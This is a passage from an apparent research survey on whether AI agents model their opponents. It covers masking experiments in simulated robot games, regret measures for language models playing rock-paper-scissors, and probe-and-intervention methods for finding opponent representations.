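Hiding the opponent is the simplest way to find out whether an agent uses what it sees of the opponent. Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2019) did this in *Adversarial Policies*, using a game between two simulated humanoid robots in which a runner tries to cross a finish line and a blocker tries to stop it. They replaced the runner's information about the blocker's position with a constant value typical of the start of a game. They tested the runner against an ordinary blocker and against an adversarial one they had trained to beat this particular runner.

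| Blocker | Runner's wins when it sees the blocker | Runner's wins when the blocker is hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 53% | 22% |
| Adversarial | 14% | 99% |

The runner benefits from seeing the ordinary blocker. Instead of blocking, the adversarial blocker falls to the ground in a contorted position and never gets up, and seeing it makes the runner move badly. Its strange behaviour alone doesn't explain this, because blockers that moved at random or not at all won less than 1% of games.

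These results are hard to explain if the runner accurately predicted what the blocker would do, since a robot lying on the ground poses little threat. They fit a policy that reacts directly to the positions of the blocker's joints. But the runner may also have a model of the blocker that failed on unusual inputs and made a wildly wrong prediction. The runner's network activations differed greatly from those in ordinary games, which is consistent with both explanations.

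Masking the opponent from the start can't distinguish a reaction from a model, because it removes the evidence both depend on. Letting the agent watch an opponent for a while before hiding it would be more informative. If the agent then plays differently against different hidden opponents, it must be using something it remembers about them.

### Predicting an opponent and adapting to it

Language models can state a prediction and choose an action, so researchers can compare the two without a probe. Riemer, Ashktorab and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, call the ability to predict others' behaviour literal theory of mind, and the ability to respond well to it functional theory of mind. They measure the second by regret per round:

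regret = (1/T) Σ (r*_t − r_t),

where T is the number of rounds, r_t is the reward the model received in round t, and r*_t is what the best response would have received.

Their simplest experiment is 100 rounds of rock-paper-scissors against an opponent that always makes the same move. A win is worth 1 point, a tie 0 and a loss −1, so a player who chooses at random has an average regret of 1. Llama-2 70B, a language model from 2023, predicted the opponent's move correctly 96.8% of the time but had a regret of 0.971. If it had played the best response to its own predictions, its regret would have been 0.048. The best language model in this experiment, Mixtral 8x7B, had a regret of 0.542.

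The high prediction score means little by itself, since a predictor that always repeats the opponent's last move would be right in at least 99 of the 100 rounds. The gap between prediction and play is more interesting, and the survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) discusses it as the "knowing-doing gap". These models are now old, but Sobotka and colleagues found a related gap between beliefs and actions in newer ones.

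Riemer and colleagues point out that functional theory of mind does not require an explicit model of the other agent. In their own test, a player can do well without predicting anything if it repeats a winning move and otherwise switches to a move it hasn't tried. In the worst case, it ties once and loses once before it finds the winning move, for a total regret of 3 points, or 0.03 per round. This is lower than the regret of every language model they tested. Passing the test is therefore no evidence of an opponent model, although failing it does show that a language model doesn't adapt.

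Riemer and colleagues also propose a way to check in advance whether a game rewards adaptation. Their method draws two opponents at random, finds the best response to one, and calculates that response's regret against the other. The average regret is 1 point per round in this version of rock-paper-scissors. When the agent holds Q against tight and loose opponents, it is 3/8 of a chip per hand. When all opponents bluff one time in three, it is zero, so no score in that game can show whether an agent adapts.

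### What internal evidence adds

Behavioural tests may not settle whether an agent models its opponent. An agent could pass every test by following a rule that nobody thought to exclude. If an agent fails, it may have no estimate of its opponent or it may have one that it doesn't use, and a probe can help distinguish these two cases.

An intervention can also separate explanations that predict the same behaviour. Suppose a researcher finds a direction from which a probe can decode the opponent's type, and changes it from "loose" to "tight" without changing what the agent has observed. If the direction encodes an estimate of the opponent, the agent should start folding in the usual game and the game with three-chip bets, but keep calling in the game where the lower card wins. If it encodes only a tendency to fold, the agent should fold in all three games. If the agent uses a separate rule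 for each game, each rule would probably require a different edit. If the direction does encode an estimate, the agent's natural mistakes should show the same pattern as the intervention, in line with Harding's misrepresentation criterion. When the probe classifies a loose opponent as "tight", the agent should fold in the first two games and call in the third.

Sober's longer chain has a step between the observed behaviour and the response. Researchers can usually only infer that step in an animal, but in a trained network they can alter it while holding the observed behaviour fixed. This would not fully answer Povinelli and Vonk, because "tight" describes how an opponent tends to bet, which they would count as a category of behaviour. An opponent model, as defined here, doesn't have to attribute mental states such as beliefs or knowledge to anyone. To show that an agent represents what another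 agent believes, researchers would have to edit its representation of that belief in a false-belief game without changing where it thinks the food is. If they change "the dominant saw the move" to "the dominant missed it", the subordinate should go for the food on the right.
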